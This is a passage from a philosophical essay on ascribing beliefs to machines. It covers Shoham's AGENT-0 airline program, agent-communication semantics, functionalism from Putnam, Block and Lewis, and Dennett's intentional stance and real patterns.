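(COMMIT (?a REQUEST ?action)
        (B (now (myfriend ?a)))
        (?a ?action))
```

The first line matches a request from anybody for any action. The second checks that the agent now believes the sender is a friend. If both conditions hold, the third line makes the agent commit to the sender that it will perform the action. Before entering the commitment, the interpreter also checks that the agent can perform the action and has no commitment to refrain from it.

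The programmer who wrote this rule need not know what anyone will ask for. The agent's friends determine that later, through their messages.

### A seat on flight 293

Shoham's main example is an airline program, adapted from one of McCarthy's. Its central idea is that confirming a reservation commits the airline to issuing a boarding pass at the right time. The program has beliefs about the flight schedule and the number of seats left on each flight. When a customer requests a boarding pass, the program commits to issuing one only if it believes that seats remain and has not already promised that passenger a pass for a flight at the same time.

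On 1 March, a passenger called Smith asks about flights from San Francisco to New York on 18 April. The program replies that flight 354 leaves at 8:30, flight 293 at 10:00, and so on. Smith requests a boarding pass for flight 354. The flight is sold out, so the rule doesn't apply and the program adds no commitment to its database. Smith learns this only when he asks whether the program is committed to giving him the pass and it answers that it isn't.

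Smith then requests a pass for flight 293. This time the rule applies, and the program becomes committed to Smith to issue the pass and to itself to reduce the number of remaining seats by one. The second commitment is a decision in Shoham's sense. When Smith asks again, the program confirms that it is committed.

Nothing more happens until 18 April. The commitment to Smith requires the program to believe, an hour before departure, that he is present. At 9:00 Smith sends a message that he is there, the program adds this to its beliefs, and the interpreter carries out the commitment by printing his boarding pass.

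We can explain every step by citing beliefs and commitments, and we can point to the database entry or rule each one refers to. With McCarthy's time-sharing system, an engineer who suspected that the program had a false belief still had to find out how the program represented it.

### How well AGENT-0 meets Shoham's conditions

Shoham's conditions for calling part of a machine a belief were a precise theory of belief, evidence that the part obeys the theory, and some use for the theory. AGENT-0 has more trouble meeting these conditions than one might expect, given that Shoham designed it.

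The theory is only partly precise. In a 1994 survey of agent languages, Wooldridge and Jennings noted that Shoham gave no semantics for AGENT-0's logic, meaning no account of what makes its formulas true. The logic of knowledge had a semantics based on distributed systems, but Shoham had not yet found an equivalent for belief and commitment.

AGENT-0 also follows the theory only in part. The interpreter never lets an agent believe both a fact and its negation, and it can check this quickly because the belief database contains no "and", "or" or "if". Without that restriction, checking consistency would be intractable or even impossible in general. But the restriction also makes the check weak. An agent can believe both "the bakery is open" and "the bakery is shut", because neither is formally the negation of the other. Commitments can conflict in a similar way unless the programmer prevents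 it, so the airline's rule needs its own test for double bookings.

According to the theory, an agent that is committed to something believes that it is. AGENT-0 can't represent this self-awareness because its belief database can't contain beliefs about beliefs or commitments. The airline program, for example, has no belief entry recording that it has promised Smith a pass. Its replies to Smith about its commitments go beyond the language's official grammar, which allows an agent to inform others only of simple facts. The program is arguably aware of its commitments, since its rules can consult the commitment database, but then some of its beliefs are outside the database called "beliefs". Shoham's group was working on a successor, AGENT-1, that would allow beliefs about attitudes.

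AGENT-0's agents believe everything they are told, which is their least lifelike feature. When a new fact contradicts an old belief, the agent discards the old one, whoever sent the message. Smith could have announced his presence from home, and the airline would have printed his pass. If he had first told the program that flight 354 had forty empty seats, it would have believed that too. Two people who kept contradicting each other could make it change its beliefs at every cycle, although Shoham introduced persistence because nobody can rely on an agent with such volatile beliefs. An agent can also inform itself of anything, which helps in programming it to reason, but Shoham left it to the programmer to prevent "self-delusion". He accepted that agents would eventually need a theory of authority to decide whom to believe.

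AGENT-0 does better on usefulness. Shoham reported a working interpreter, a separate version at Hewlett Packard and about half a dozen projects experimenting with variants of the language. This shows that people could program in terms of beliefs and commitments. It is weaker evidence that the theory of belief helped them, because they might have done as well with the same databases under other names. The theory's clearest contribution is the automatic check on capability, which follows from the idea that agents make commitments in good faith.

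### Devices built without beliefs

The interpreter works only for machines that contain these databases. Shoham thought it would be ridiculous to make every robot arm designer add beliefs to the differential equations. Ordinary devices would therefore need agentification, the translation of a device's description into an agent program. To describe the devices, his group developed temporal automata, a formalism that could represent continuous time and processes running without a common clock.

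A camera shows why Shoham expected it to be hard. Suppose that in dim light the meter gives a low reading and the flash charges. We could say that the camera believes the scene is dark when the reading is low, and then decides to charge the flash. We could also say that it believes this only once the flash is charging, and treat the reading as something like a message. Both descriptions fit the normal sequence of events, but they differ if the flash circuit fails. Under the first, the camera still believes the scene is dark, while under the second it never comes to believe it. The general constraints on belief don't favour either description. Shoham suggested that somebody should specify in advance what certain readings mean, which would settle the matter by letting a person choose.

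### When "belief" names a data structure

In AGENT-0, however, we know where the beliefs are. The entry about Smith's presence is as real as anything else in the computer's memory. A technician can read it without finding it useful, and if she deletes it before the interpreter acts on it, Smith gets no boarding pass. If the question were only whether "the program believes that Smith is present" corresponds to a definite physical state, the answer would be yes.

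But defining a database entry as a belief doesn't make it one, just as naming a program's main loop UNDERSTAND doesn't make the program understand. A better argument for calling the entry a belief is that it behaves somewhat like one. It arrives through a message, stays until something contradicts it, affects what the program does and can be sent to another agent. The expired session record that makes a web server "think" a user has logged out also does most of this, without being called a belief.

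If this behaviour is what matters, it doesn't matter what the database is called. If a programmer rewrote the airline program to keep the number of seats in an ordinary variable, and it otherwise behaved as before, it would be odd to say that the program no longer had any belief about the seats. Rao and Georgeff were more flexible, using "beliefs" for whatever component carries information about the environment and is updated as the system senses it, whether that component is a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

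Shoham later extended the database idea to intention. In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), he observed that logical work on belief and knowledge had flourished while work on intention lagged, and he proposed treating intention as a database problem. A planner records its intended actions in one database and its beliefs in another, and the two must remain coherent as either changes. In a 2010 talk, *Logics of Intention and the Database Perspective*, he called this "an unabashed computational perspective".

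Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues recount that he also distinguished psychological, social and artifactual perspectives on intention, each with its own standard for judging a theory. A theory that helps someone build a good planner may therefore succeed as engineering even if it is poor psychology. The same presumably holds for AGENT-0's treatment of belief.

### Agents that can't see into each other

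A programmer can look up what her own agent believes, but researchers ran into trouble when they tried to use beliefs to define the meaning of messages between agents from different makers. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, proposed a common language for such messages in 1997. Its definitions referred to the agents' beliefs and intentions, so an agent uses "inform" correctly only if it believes what it says.

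Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how anyone could test whether a program complies with a standard such as FIPA's. The test would have to establish whether the program believes the content of its message, and Wooldridge said that nobody understood how to attribute mental states of this kind to programs. In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000), he argued more generally that a theory of agents must have an interpretation in some concrete model of computation before we can claim it describes real systems.

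Wooldridge's own solution was to replace belief with knowledge as researchers in distributed computing define it. An agent may inform another of a fact only if it knows the fact in this sense, and Wooldridge stressed that the fact need not be stored in a database or a variable. Whether a program complies depends on its possible states, so one can in principle settle the question by proof. The rule is also much stricter, since an agent cannot know something false. If Smith lies about being at the airport and the airline program passes this on, the program breaks Wooldridge's rule even though it believes what it said.

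Munindar Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* makes the more radical objection that communication is public, whereas beliefs and intentions are private. A person who raises his hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not he meant to. Singh added that under the theories then available, we couldn't uniquely determine an agent's beliefs even if we knew every detail of its construction. AGENT-0's explicit list of beliefs is a counterexample only for people who accept Shoham's label for the list, and a rival manufacturer has no reason to accept it.

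Singh defined messages through commitments instead. When one agent informs another that a flight leaves at ten, it commits to the other that this is true. It also commits to being sincere, and it commits to the wider group that it has reason to know this. Belief enters this account only as something the speaker can be held to. An agent can break a commitment, but further commitments usually restrict when it may do so and may require it to take on another in its place.

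This is quite different from a commitment in AGENT-0. Suppose that in April a technician accidentally deletes the entry that pairs Smith with his boarding pass. In Shoham's sense the program is no longer committed to Smith, and on the 18th it prints nothing. Smith will complain that he was promised a pass, and on Singh's account he is right, because the program told him in March that it was committed. If the technician had instead deleted the number of seats on flight 293, we would naturally say that the program no longer had any belief about them. So although a program's beliefs may depend on its present state, its promises depend at least partly on what it said and to whom.

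## Functionalism: mental states as roles that physical states fill

If the airline program can have beliefs whatever its database is called, perhaps a state counts as a belief because of what it does in the system. Functionalists hold this about all mental states. A state is a belief, a desire or a pain, they say, because of what causes it, what behaviour it causes and how it interacts with other mental states. It doesn't matter what the state is made of. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalism in one version or another remains the most widely accepted theory of what mental states are.

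We already think about many ordinary objects this way. In *What Is Functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block (2007) gives the example of a valve-lifter, which is anything that lifts the valves in an engine of the right kind. A camshaft is one device that does this job, but an engineer could design others.

Functionalists developed their view partly in response to two older ones. Behaviourists defined mental states through behaviour. But as Block points out, a person who wants an ice cream won't reach for it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if her desire to lose weight is stronger. A definition of her desire therefore has to mention her other mental states, as functionalist definitions do. Identity theorists held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to prevent creatures with brains unlike ours from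 sharing our beliefs, however similar their behaviour and internal organisation. If so, no computer could share our beliefs either.

### A drink machine with two states

The philosopher Hilary Putnam compared a person's mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a fixed table that gives an output and a next state for each state and input. In 1960 Putnam still denied that mental states were Turing machine states, but by 1967 he had come close to saying they were. Philosophers call this view machine functionalism.

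Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates it with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It accepts nickels, worth five cents, and dimes, worth ten:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nickel** | Emit nothing; go to state 2 | Emit a Coke; go to state 1 |
| **Dime** | Emit a Coke; stay in state 1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

A customer with two nickels gets nothing for the first, which puts the machine into state 2, and a Coke for the second, which returns it to state 1. If she follows her first nickel with a dime, she gets a Coke and a nickel in change. Block offers this as a crude picture of machine functionalism. One could say that the machine wants ten cents in state 1 and five cents in state 2, but Block adds that no functionalist would claim a Coke machine desires anything. Machine functionalism concerns states in a much more complex table.

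The table doesn't describe the two states except by relating them to coins, drinks and each other. A method named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey turns these relations into a definition. We write the whole table as one sentence and replace the names of the states with variables:

There are states *x* and *y* such that

- if the machine is in *x* and receives a nickel, it emits nothing and goes into *y*;
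- if it is in *x* and receives a dime, it emits a Coke and stays in *x*;
- if it is in *y* and receives a nickel, it emits a Coke and goes into *x*; and
- if it is in *y* and receives a dime, it emits a Coke and a nickel and goes into *x*.

This is the Ramsey sentence of the table. If *T*(*x*,*y*) abbreviates the four clauses, we can write it as ∃*x*∃*y* *T*(*x*,*y*). It says that the machine has two states related in this way. We can now define state 1:

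A machine is in state 1 if and only if ∃*x*∃*y* (*T*(*x*,*y*) and the machine is in *x*).

For state 2, we change the last *x* to *y*. The definitions aren't circular, because they mention only coins, drinks and unnamed states. They also distinguish the two states, since a nickel buys a Coke in one but not the other. Block points out that the Ramsey sentence of current physics, by contrast, would give protons and antiprotons the same role, although they are different particles and annihilate each other.

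### The role and what fills it

The four clauses describe the *role* of state 1. The physical state that fills this role in a particular machine is the role's *realizer*. The realizer might be a raised lever in one drink machine and a low voltage in another. Block adds that a machine's parts could be scattered around the world and communicate by radio. Philosophers call the role *multiply realizable* because such different states can fill it.

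Conversely, Block (1996) notes in *What is functionalism?* that one type of transistor can do different jobs in different machines. We therefore can't tell from a raised lever alone that a drink machine is in state 1. We have to know how the rest of the mechanism would respond, including to coins that nobody inserts.

Functional states are further removed from physical detail than temperature is. Hot wood and hot metal share a physical property, the average energy of their molecules. Block argues that it is hard to think of a comparable physical property shared by all possible machines in state 1 and by nothing else. These machines instead share a *second-order* property, the property of having some other property that fills the role.

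A role is therefore an abstraction, but whether a machine has a state that fills it is a matter of fact. If a broken drink machine keeps every coin and never gives anything back, none of its states fills the role of state 1, even if its owner says that it wants ten cents. So for a functionalist, someone who says that a server believes something can leave out nearly all the physical detail and still state a fact about the server.

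Functionalists disagree about whether a mental state is the role or the state that fills it. Putnam and Jerry Fodor identified it with the functional state, and concluded that mental states are probably not physical states. David Armstrong and David Lewis identified it with whatever fills the role, and concluded that in human beings it probably is a physical state. Block explains Lewis's view with the phrase "the winning number", which may refer to 17 in one lottery and 596 in another, though the two numbers have nothing relevant in common except that they won. Similarly, "pain" might refer to a brain state in a person and a circuit state in a robot.

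Suppose a time-sharing system believes that a user has exhausted his quota. On Lewis's view, the belief might be a pattern in the system's memory. On Putnam's view, the belief is the system's having some state that plays the role of such a belief. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because on both views the system has the belief only if one of its states plays that role. Block similarly argues that both sides must say that what all pains have in common is their role.

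Functional definitions don't suit every word we use about minds. Block imagines a newly created cell-for-cell duplicate of you. You may remember your bar mitzvah, but the duplicate can't, because it never had one. Likewise, if someone copies the airline program the day before Smith's flight, the copy will have the same databases but will never have promised Smith anything. Block therefore restricts functionalism to states that depend only on what is inside the person, and leaves open whether doing so makes the theory less interesting.

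### Where the roles come from

The designer of a drink machine can supply its table, but nobody has such a table for a human being, so analytic functionalists take the roles from common sense. David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained how with a story about a detective reconstructing a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. In his account, X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe.

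The listeners learn what the names "X", "Y" and "Z" mean only from the story. If they discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. They don't have to decide whether identifying the two would be convenient. If the story fits nobody, the names refer to nothing. But if the detective makes a small mistake, such as saying that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the names still refer to the people who come closest to fitting the story, provided they come close enough.

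Lewis treated everyday psychology as a story of this kind. We collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements cause one another, including only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A few may be wrong, so the states have to satisfy only most of them. "Belief", "desire" and "pain" then name whatever states fill the roles the platitudes describe. Lewis admitted that nobody introduced these words this way, but he hypothesized that they mean what they would have meant if somebody had. If physiologists found that a certain neural state fills the role of pain, it would follow logically that pain is that neural state, just as it follows that X is Plum.

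On this account, we can replace the word "belief" with a definition that uses no mental terms. Lewis concluded that beliefs are real, though an instrumentalist might take the same definition as evidence that they are fictions. He held that if a theory is true, whatever exists according to the theory really exists. For example, the detective's X, Y and Z are ordinary people, even though he introduced them only through his theory.

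People can believe too many things for a theory to list each belief separately. Lewis proposed that there is just one state of belief, which relates people to propositions, much as temperature in degrees centigrade relates objects to numbers. Block adds that the theory must capture how beliefs are related. For example, the belief that John loves Mary and the belief that Mary loves John are about the same two people.

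Common sense may be a poor guide to the roles that define mental states. Block notes that platitudes about these states are often wrong and can fail to distinguish different states. For example, tannin gives wine a taste that wine drinkers recognise at once, but few people know what typically causes this taste or what it leads to. He also imagines doctors taking out a person's brain for cleaning while it stays connected to her body by radio. If her body is destroyed during the cleaning, she may go on thinking, though her thoughts no longer lead to any of the usual behaviour.

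Block gave the name *psychofunctionalism* to the view that the roles come from scientific psychology. Psychofunctionalists need not define inputs and outputs in terms of what anyone can observe. They can treat nerve signals as inputs and outputs, for example, and the isolated brain could still send and receive the right ones.

### Does the role cause anything?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised an objection to the view that mental states are distinct from their realizers. Suppose a drink machine's state 1 is realized by a raised lever, which lets a dime release a Coke. The lever and the dime seem to account completely for the Coke's release, so it is unclear what being in state 1 adds. Kim argued that a physical event with a sufficient physical cause doesn't normally also have a separate mental cause. An event can have two sufficient causes, as when two riflemen hit a prisoner at the same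 moment, but it would be strange if every action did. If the time-sharing system's belief is distinct from what is in its memory, the contents of memory alone seem to cause the system's behavior.

Lewis can reply that the belief is the realizer, so the two don't compete as causes. Block quotes Lewis's earlier claim that an account like his allows experiences to be real, with causes and effects of their own. Kim accepted something similar for states that we can define by their roles, holding that each instance has the same causal powers as its realizer. But this reply implies that the role, which two different machines share when they believe the same thing, isn't itself what causes their behaviour.

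Other functionalists say that the role can explain what made the difference better than the realizer can. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson one, so it seems more accurate to say that it pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet. Similarly, if a mechanic had replaced the drink machine's lever with a chip that does the same job, the customer would still have got a Coke and no change for her dime. If the machine had been in state 2, she would have got change as well. So we explain why she got no change by saying that the machine was in state 1, not that it contained a raised lever.

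Kim could answer that this shows only which description explains best, not that the role is a further cause. That seems right, but a realist about machine beliefs doesn't need a further cause. When an engineer corrects an outdated quota in memory, she changes the system's belief by changing the memory, and the system then runs the user's job. The exclusion objection also seems to apply to valve-lifters, since a particular camshaft does all the lifting, yet few people would conclude that valve-lifters aren't real.

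### McCarthy's definitions and Lewis's

McCarthy's definition of belief is close to these. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he cites Putnam's "On Properties" (1970) as also proposing what amount to second-order definitions of psychological properties. He agrees with Armstrong that one could define mental concepts in terms of brain states, but thinks Armstrong's methods are too weak even to define the properties of computer programs because they rely on dispositions.

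Like Lewis, McCarthy defined belief through a whole structure. His belief predicate *B*(*s*,*p*) also avoids a weakness of the simplest machine functionalism, which identifies each mental state with a total state of the machine. A drink machine is in only one total state at a time, but a person can want lunch and believe that it is Tuesday at the same time. The predicate avoids this problem because it can match a single total state *s* with many sentences *p*.

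McCarthy and Lewis treated rival interpretations differently. If two trios of suspects fit the detective's story equally well, Lewis was inclined to say that the story is false and the names refer to nobody. But if several belief predicates fit a machine equally well, McCarthy kept the beliefs that they all ascribe to it. He compared finding a good predicate to solving a cryptogram. Solvers guess the type of cipher and what some of the text means, and stop when they get a plausible message. They can't prove that no other solution exists, but people almost never find a second one unless the cryptogram is very short.

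McCarthy also let the person describing the machine choose the language of its beliefs, noting that someone writing in English could report all of them in French sentences. Lewis's comparison with temperature suggests that this choice does not make the beliefs themselves depend on the describer. If belief relates a system to propositions, choosing French or English is like choosing Fahrenheit or Celsius. McCarthy wrote that he had come to favour propositions over sentences as the objects of belief.

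A more important difference is that McCarthy's criteria include rationality and economy. Lewis's platitudes describe what causes what, so a physiologist could in principle check whether a brain state fits them. McCarthy's criterion of economy compares descriptions of the machine, so it doesn't specify a causal role that a part of the machine could fill.

This brings McCarthy close to interpretationism, the view that a system has the attitudes that the best interpretation of its behaviour gives it. Lewis moved in that direction too. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how these facts determine what he believes, desires and means. Lewis's answer relied on several principles, including charity, which is roughly that Karl should believe and desire what would be reasonable for someone with his history. Another is that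 Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis thought such principles belong to our common-sense theory of persons, so they help to specify the role of belief. A functionalist can therefore require a believer to be fairly rational.

McCarthy's view falls somewhere between functionalism and interpretationism. Many interpretationists rely only on conditions that an interpreter could notice without knowing the believer's internal structure (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). McCarthy was closer to the functionalists in that he wanted a belief predicate to account for a machine's changes of internal state as well as its behaviour, and he preferred to treat those changes as changes of belief where this was reasonable. But for him a good set of beliefs is one that agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, which is a standard for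 interpretations.

### How much a thermostat would have to do

Functionalists can disagree about McCarthy's thermostat even if they agree on how it works. Suppose our whole theory of the belief that a room is too cold is that cold air causes the belief and the belief turns on the heating. By Ramsey's method, a system has this belief if it is in a state that cold air causes and that turns on the heating, so a thermostat easily qualifies.

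To show how easy such a theory is to satisfy, Block invents an equally simple one about pain: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Someone could build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape recording of "Ouch", and give it two states that play the roles of pain and worry. When its skin was damaged, the machine would be in pain by the theory's definition, but nobody would think it was.

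The everyday theory of belief is much richer. A woman who believes that her room is too cold may put on a jumper, close the window or ask whether the boiler has broken. If she wants to keep flowers fresh, she may be pleased. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants, and she can combine the ideas of the room and the cold with other ideas. A thermostat has one state connected to one sensor and one switch. It falls far short of satisfying most of our platitudes about belief, so on Lewis's account it believes nothing. The airline program comes closer, because it can learn about free seats in several ways and uses what it has learned to answer questions and make promises.

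Some philosophers set weaker conditions for belief. Robert Stalnaker holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that, on his theory, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that serve its goals. A thermostat would seem to qualify too, if keeping the room at the set temperature counts as its goal.

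A role can also be defined in too much detail. If it includes every cause and effect that might matter, hardly any two systems will share a belief. Block recalls an example he and Fodor used, in which one person says "damn" when she stubs her toe and another says "darn". If this difference changes the role of their pains, it also changes the role of every state connected with those pains, and so on through their whole minds. By the same reasoning, two copies of a delivery program that display error messages in different languages could never share the belief that the bakery is shut.

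So the dispute over the thermostat is mostly about the word "belief". Once we have specified a role, the thermostat's mechanism determines whether one of its states fills it. Lewis thought that what everyone knows about belief already fixes the role, so we can't adjust it to include or exclude thermostats. But his theory requires only that a system come near enough to filling the role, and he gave no measure of how near is enough. He called the notion "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". It is much harder to apply to the machines between thermostats and people than to either of those, which are easy cases.

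### Too many minds or too few

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argued that whatever roles functionalists choose, their theory will be either *liberal* or *chauvinist*. A liberal theory ascribes mental states to things that don't have them, and a chauvinist theory denies mental states to things that do. Functionalists had themselves criticised behaviourism as liberal and the identity theory as chauvinist.

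Block's best-known example of liberalism is the nation of China. Suppose a table like the drink machine's, but vastly larger, describes your mind. The Chinese government gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one simple task. Satellites display a letter that everyone can see, representing the current state. When the letter is G and a certain signal arrives, for example, one citizen sends a particular signal to an artificial body and has the letter changed to M. Together the citizens follow the whole table, so for an hour the body does whatever you would have done. According to machine functionalism, the system of people, radios and body has your mental states. Block doubted that it has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything.

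The system would be very slow, but Block didn't think this mattered, because we might meet intelligent beings who seem almost motionless to us and whose conversations we can follow only on time-lapse film. It also doesn't matter that a flood of the Yangtze could disrupt the system, since a bomb can stop a computer too.

Putnam had tried to exclude such cases, including swarms of bees, by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can have parts that could feel pain themselves. Block replied by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. If you settled in their part of the universe, after a few years of eating and breathing you would consist mostly of these ships. Block saw no reason why this should make you any less able to think or feel pain.

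A functionalist can also say that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't look capable of feeling either. Block raised this point himself and answered that we know brains can have feelings because we have brains and feelings, but we have no such evidence about crowds with radios.

That answer concerns feelings, and Block thought belief was different. Two people might be functionally equivalent even though red things look to one of them the way green things look to the other. But if one person believes *p* and not *q*, and another believes *q* and not *p*, Block found it hard to see how they could be functionally equivalent, because in some possible situation they would surely act differently. He also considered a system in which small people carry out the basic operations of human psychology. If remembering something consists in storing a sentence-like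 object that expresses it, and one of these people has stored such an object, we may have reason to say that the system remembers. The China example is therefore a much weaker objection to the claim that machines have beliefs than to the claim that they have feelings.

Beliefs and feelings may not be completely separable. If you have a headache, you also believe that you have one, and a system with your functional organisation would be in a state with the same role as that belief. If the system feels nothing, either it is mistaken about having a headache or it doesn't have the belief. Block thought it could be mistaken, but he acknowledged that if nobody can be wrong about being in pain, a functionalism that fails for feelings would also fail for some beliefs.

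One way to avoid liberalism is to demand more similarity to human beings. William Lycan suggested including much of human physiology in the theory. That would exclude the nation of China, but also every computer. Psychofunctionalists have a similar problem if the roles come from human psychology. Block imagined Martians who trade with us, read our novels and study our philosophy journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work differently from ours. They might rely on calculation where we rely on memory, or reason from many axioms and few rules where we use few axioms and many rules. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians believe nothing. The same argument applies to a computer that behaves much as we do but processes information differently.

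Functionalism also has trouble specifying the inputs and outputs. If they have to be nerve signals, no machine without nerves can have beliefs, and if the outputs have to be movements of arms and legs, neither can a creature shaped like a snake. We could require only that a system have some inputs and outputs, but that would count too many systems as having minds. Block imagined a rich sheikh who takes control of the Bolivian economy and manipulates its credits, debits and growth rates until they have the same pattern of causes and effects as his own mind. Block considered it obvious that the economy could not have mental states.

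Block considered one possible solution. Psychologists might eventually study many kinds of thinking creature and find laws for all or most of them, just as biologists started with the organisms they knew and later found general laws of heredity. The role of belief would then come from this universal psychology. But Block didn't know whether such a science was possible. He suspected that it would need a whole family of concepts resembling belief, that these would depend partly on which creatures we happened to discover first, and that there would still be no definite answer for many possible creatures.

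## Dennett: belief as a pattern that predicts behaviour

Functionalists define belief by what a state does inside a system, but they disagree about how much it must do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett started from prediction instead. We can predict what many things will do by treating them as rational, and he later argued that anything we can predict well enough this way has beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy wrote that Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very similar to his own. Shoham also cited Dennett as a predecessor.

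### One chess program, three predictions

Dennett's main example was a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies for doing this, which he called stances. Suppose your bishop attacks the program's rook, and the program has thirty legal moves.

From the *physical stance*, you predict the computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. You would have to follow the electrical effects of your last move through the whole machine until it displayed a reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice. The physical stance is more useful when something breaks, since it takes very little physics to predict that an unplugged computer won't make a move.

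From the *design stance*, you assume that each part does its job and ignore what it is made of. If you have the program, you can follow its instructions yourself. Suppose it examines every sequence of four moves, adds up the value of the pieces left on each side and chooses the move that leads to the best result. With about thirty moves available each time, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences to check. Following the instructions would reproduce any mistakes in the program, so your prediction would be right unless the computer broke down, but you would run out of time long before you finished.

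From the *intentional stance*, you treat the program as a rational agent. You assume that it wants to win, and that it knows where the pieces are and that a rook is worth more than a bishop. You therefore predict that it will probably move the rook or take your bishop. This prediction takes seconds, but it assumes that the program is well designed as well as in working order. If you set a trap six moves deep, you may wrongly expect the program to avoid it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) thought that you can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves from this stance, which would leave three here.

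The same person can use all three stances without contradicting herself. She might adopt the intentional stance to play against the program, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair the computer.

Dennett (1981) explained in *True Believers* that we ascribe the beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Its beliefs will normally be the truths that are available from its experience and relevant to its interests. A false belief needs a special explanation. For example, we could say that the program believes your knight is still on its old square if we know that nobody entered your last move.

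### A free choice with an objective result

In 1971 Dennett sounded like an instrumentalist. He thought worrying about whether a chess computer *really* had beliefs was misplaced, because he claimed only that ascribing beliefs to it helps us explain and predict its moves. We could call them "belief-analogues" instead, he said, and make the same predictions. By 1981 he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

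This seems to let too many things count as having beliefs. Dennett considered the lectern he was speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that we already knew this and chose the lectern's beliefs to fit, so the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, although it does for a chess program.

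But how much a strategy helps us depends on what alternatives we have. Someone who knows nothing about thermostats may find it helpful to say that one believes the room is cold, while an engineer doesn't need to. Dennett agreed that it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He answered that each observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

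To defend this, he imagined Martians who can predict everything we do by calculating the movements of particles. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, calls the caller "dear", repeats that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian, who needs far more information to make the same prediction. For instance, he has to know that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.

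Dennett argued that such Martians would miss something real. Suppose they calculate exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares. He could have placed the same order with different movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it for prediction.

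Dennett also held that beliefs understood in this way have effects. A restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. We can predict the difference from what people in each city will believe when they see the sign, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. Dennett thought that finding a predictive pattern of this kind amounts to finding a cause.

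### Bars, noise and bits

If belief is a pattern, we need to know when a pattern is real. Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, but his critics disagreed about whether centres of gravity were useful fictions or perfectly real. In *Real Patterns* he gave the example of the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. He was less interested in whether such abstract objects exist than in what makes some of them worth taking seriously.

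Dennett's test case was a set of six frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced them all by printing ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, which gives five black bars, and adding random errors. The error rates range from 1 per cent in frame D to 50 per cent in frame F, according to the reprint of the essay in the anthology *Emergence* (Bedau and Humphreys, 2008).

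Suppose we want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. Listing each of its 900 dots as black or white takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than such a list. Dennett concluded that a frame contains a real pattern if some description of the frame is shorter than the list. The description can be "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions", so a pattern can be real even if the frame doesn't follow it perfectly.

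Dennett did not calculate the lengths, but we can estimate them with standard information theory. If a proportion *q* of the dots are exceptions, an efficient code needs on average about 900 × *H*(*q*) bits to specify them, where *H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). Suppose it takes another 40 bits to state the rule:

| Frame | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the rule | Saving on 900 bits |
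|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 113 | 787 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 462 | 438 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 770 | 130 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 863 | 37 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 940 | None |

Frame F came from the same program as the others, but the errors have destroyed its bars, so using the rule only makes the description longer.

For Dennett, a pattern is real whether or not anyone can come up with the shorter description. In frame B, for example, the obvious way to list the exceptions is to number the dots. This takes ten bits for each exception, so the ninety exceptions take 900 bits and we save nothing. Someone who knew only this method would wrongly conclude that the frame had no pattern, though a better code almost halves the description's length.

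Whether frame E has a pattern by this test also depends on the language we use to state the rule. A clumsier language might need 80 bits, and then E would have no pattern. The choice of language matters less as the data increase. With ten times as many dots and the same error rate, the saving in E would be about 766 bits before we count the bits needed to state the rule. Likewise, a long record of a machine's behaviour can show whether it has a certain belief when a few observations may not.

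### From dots to beliefs

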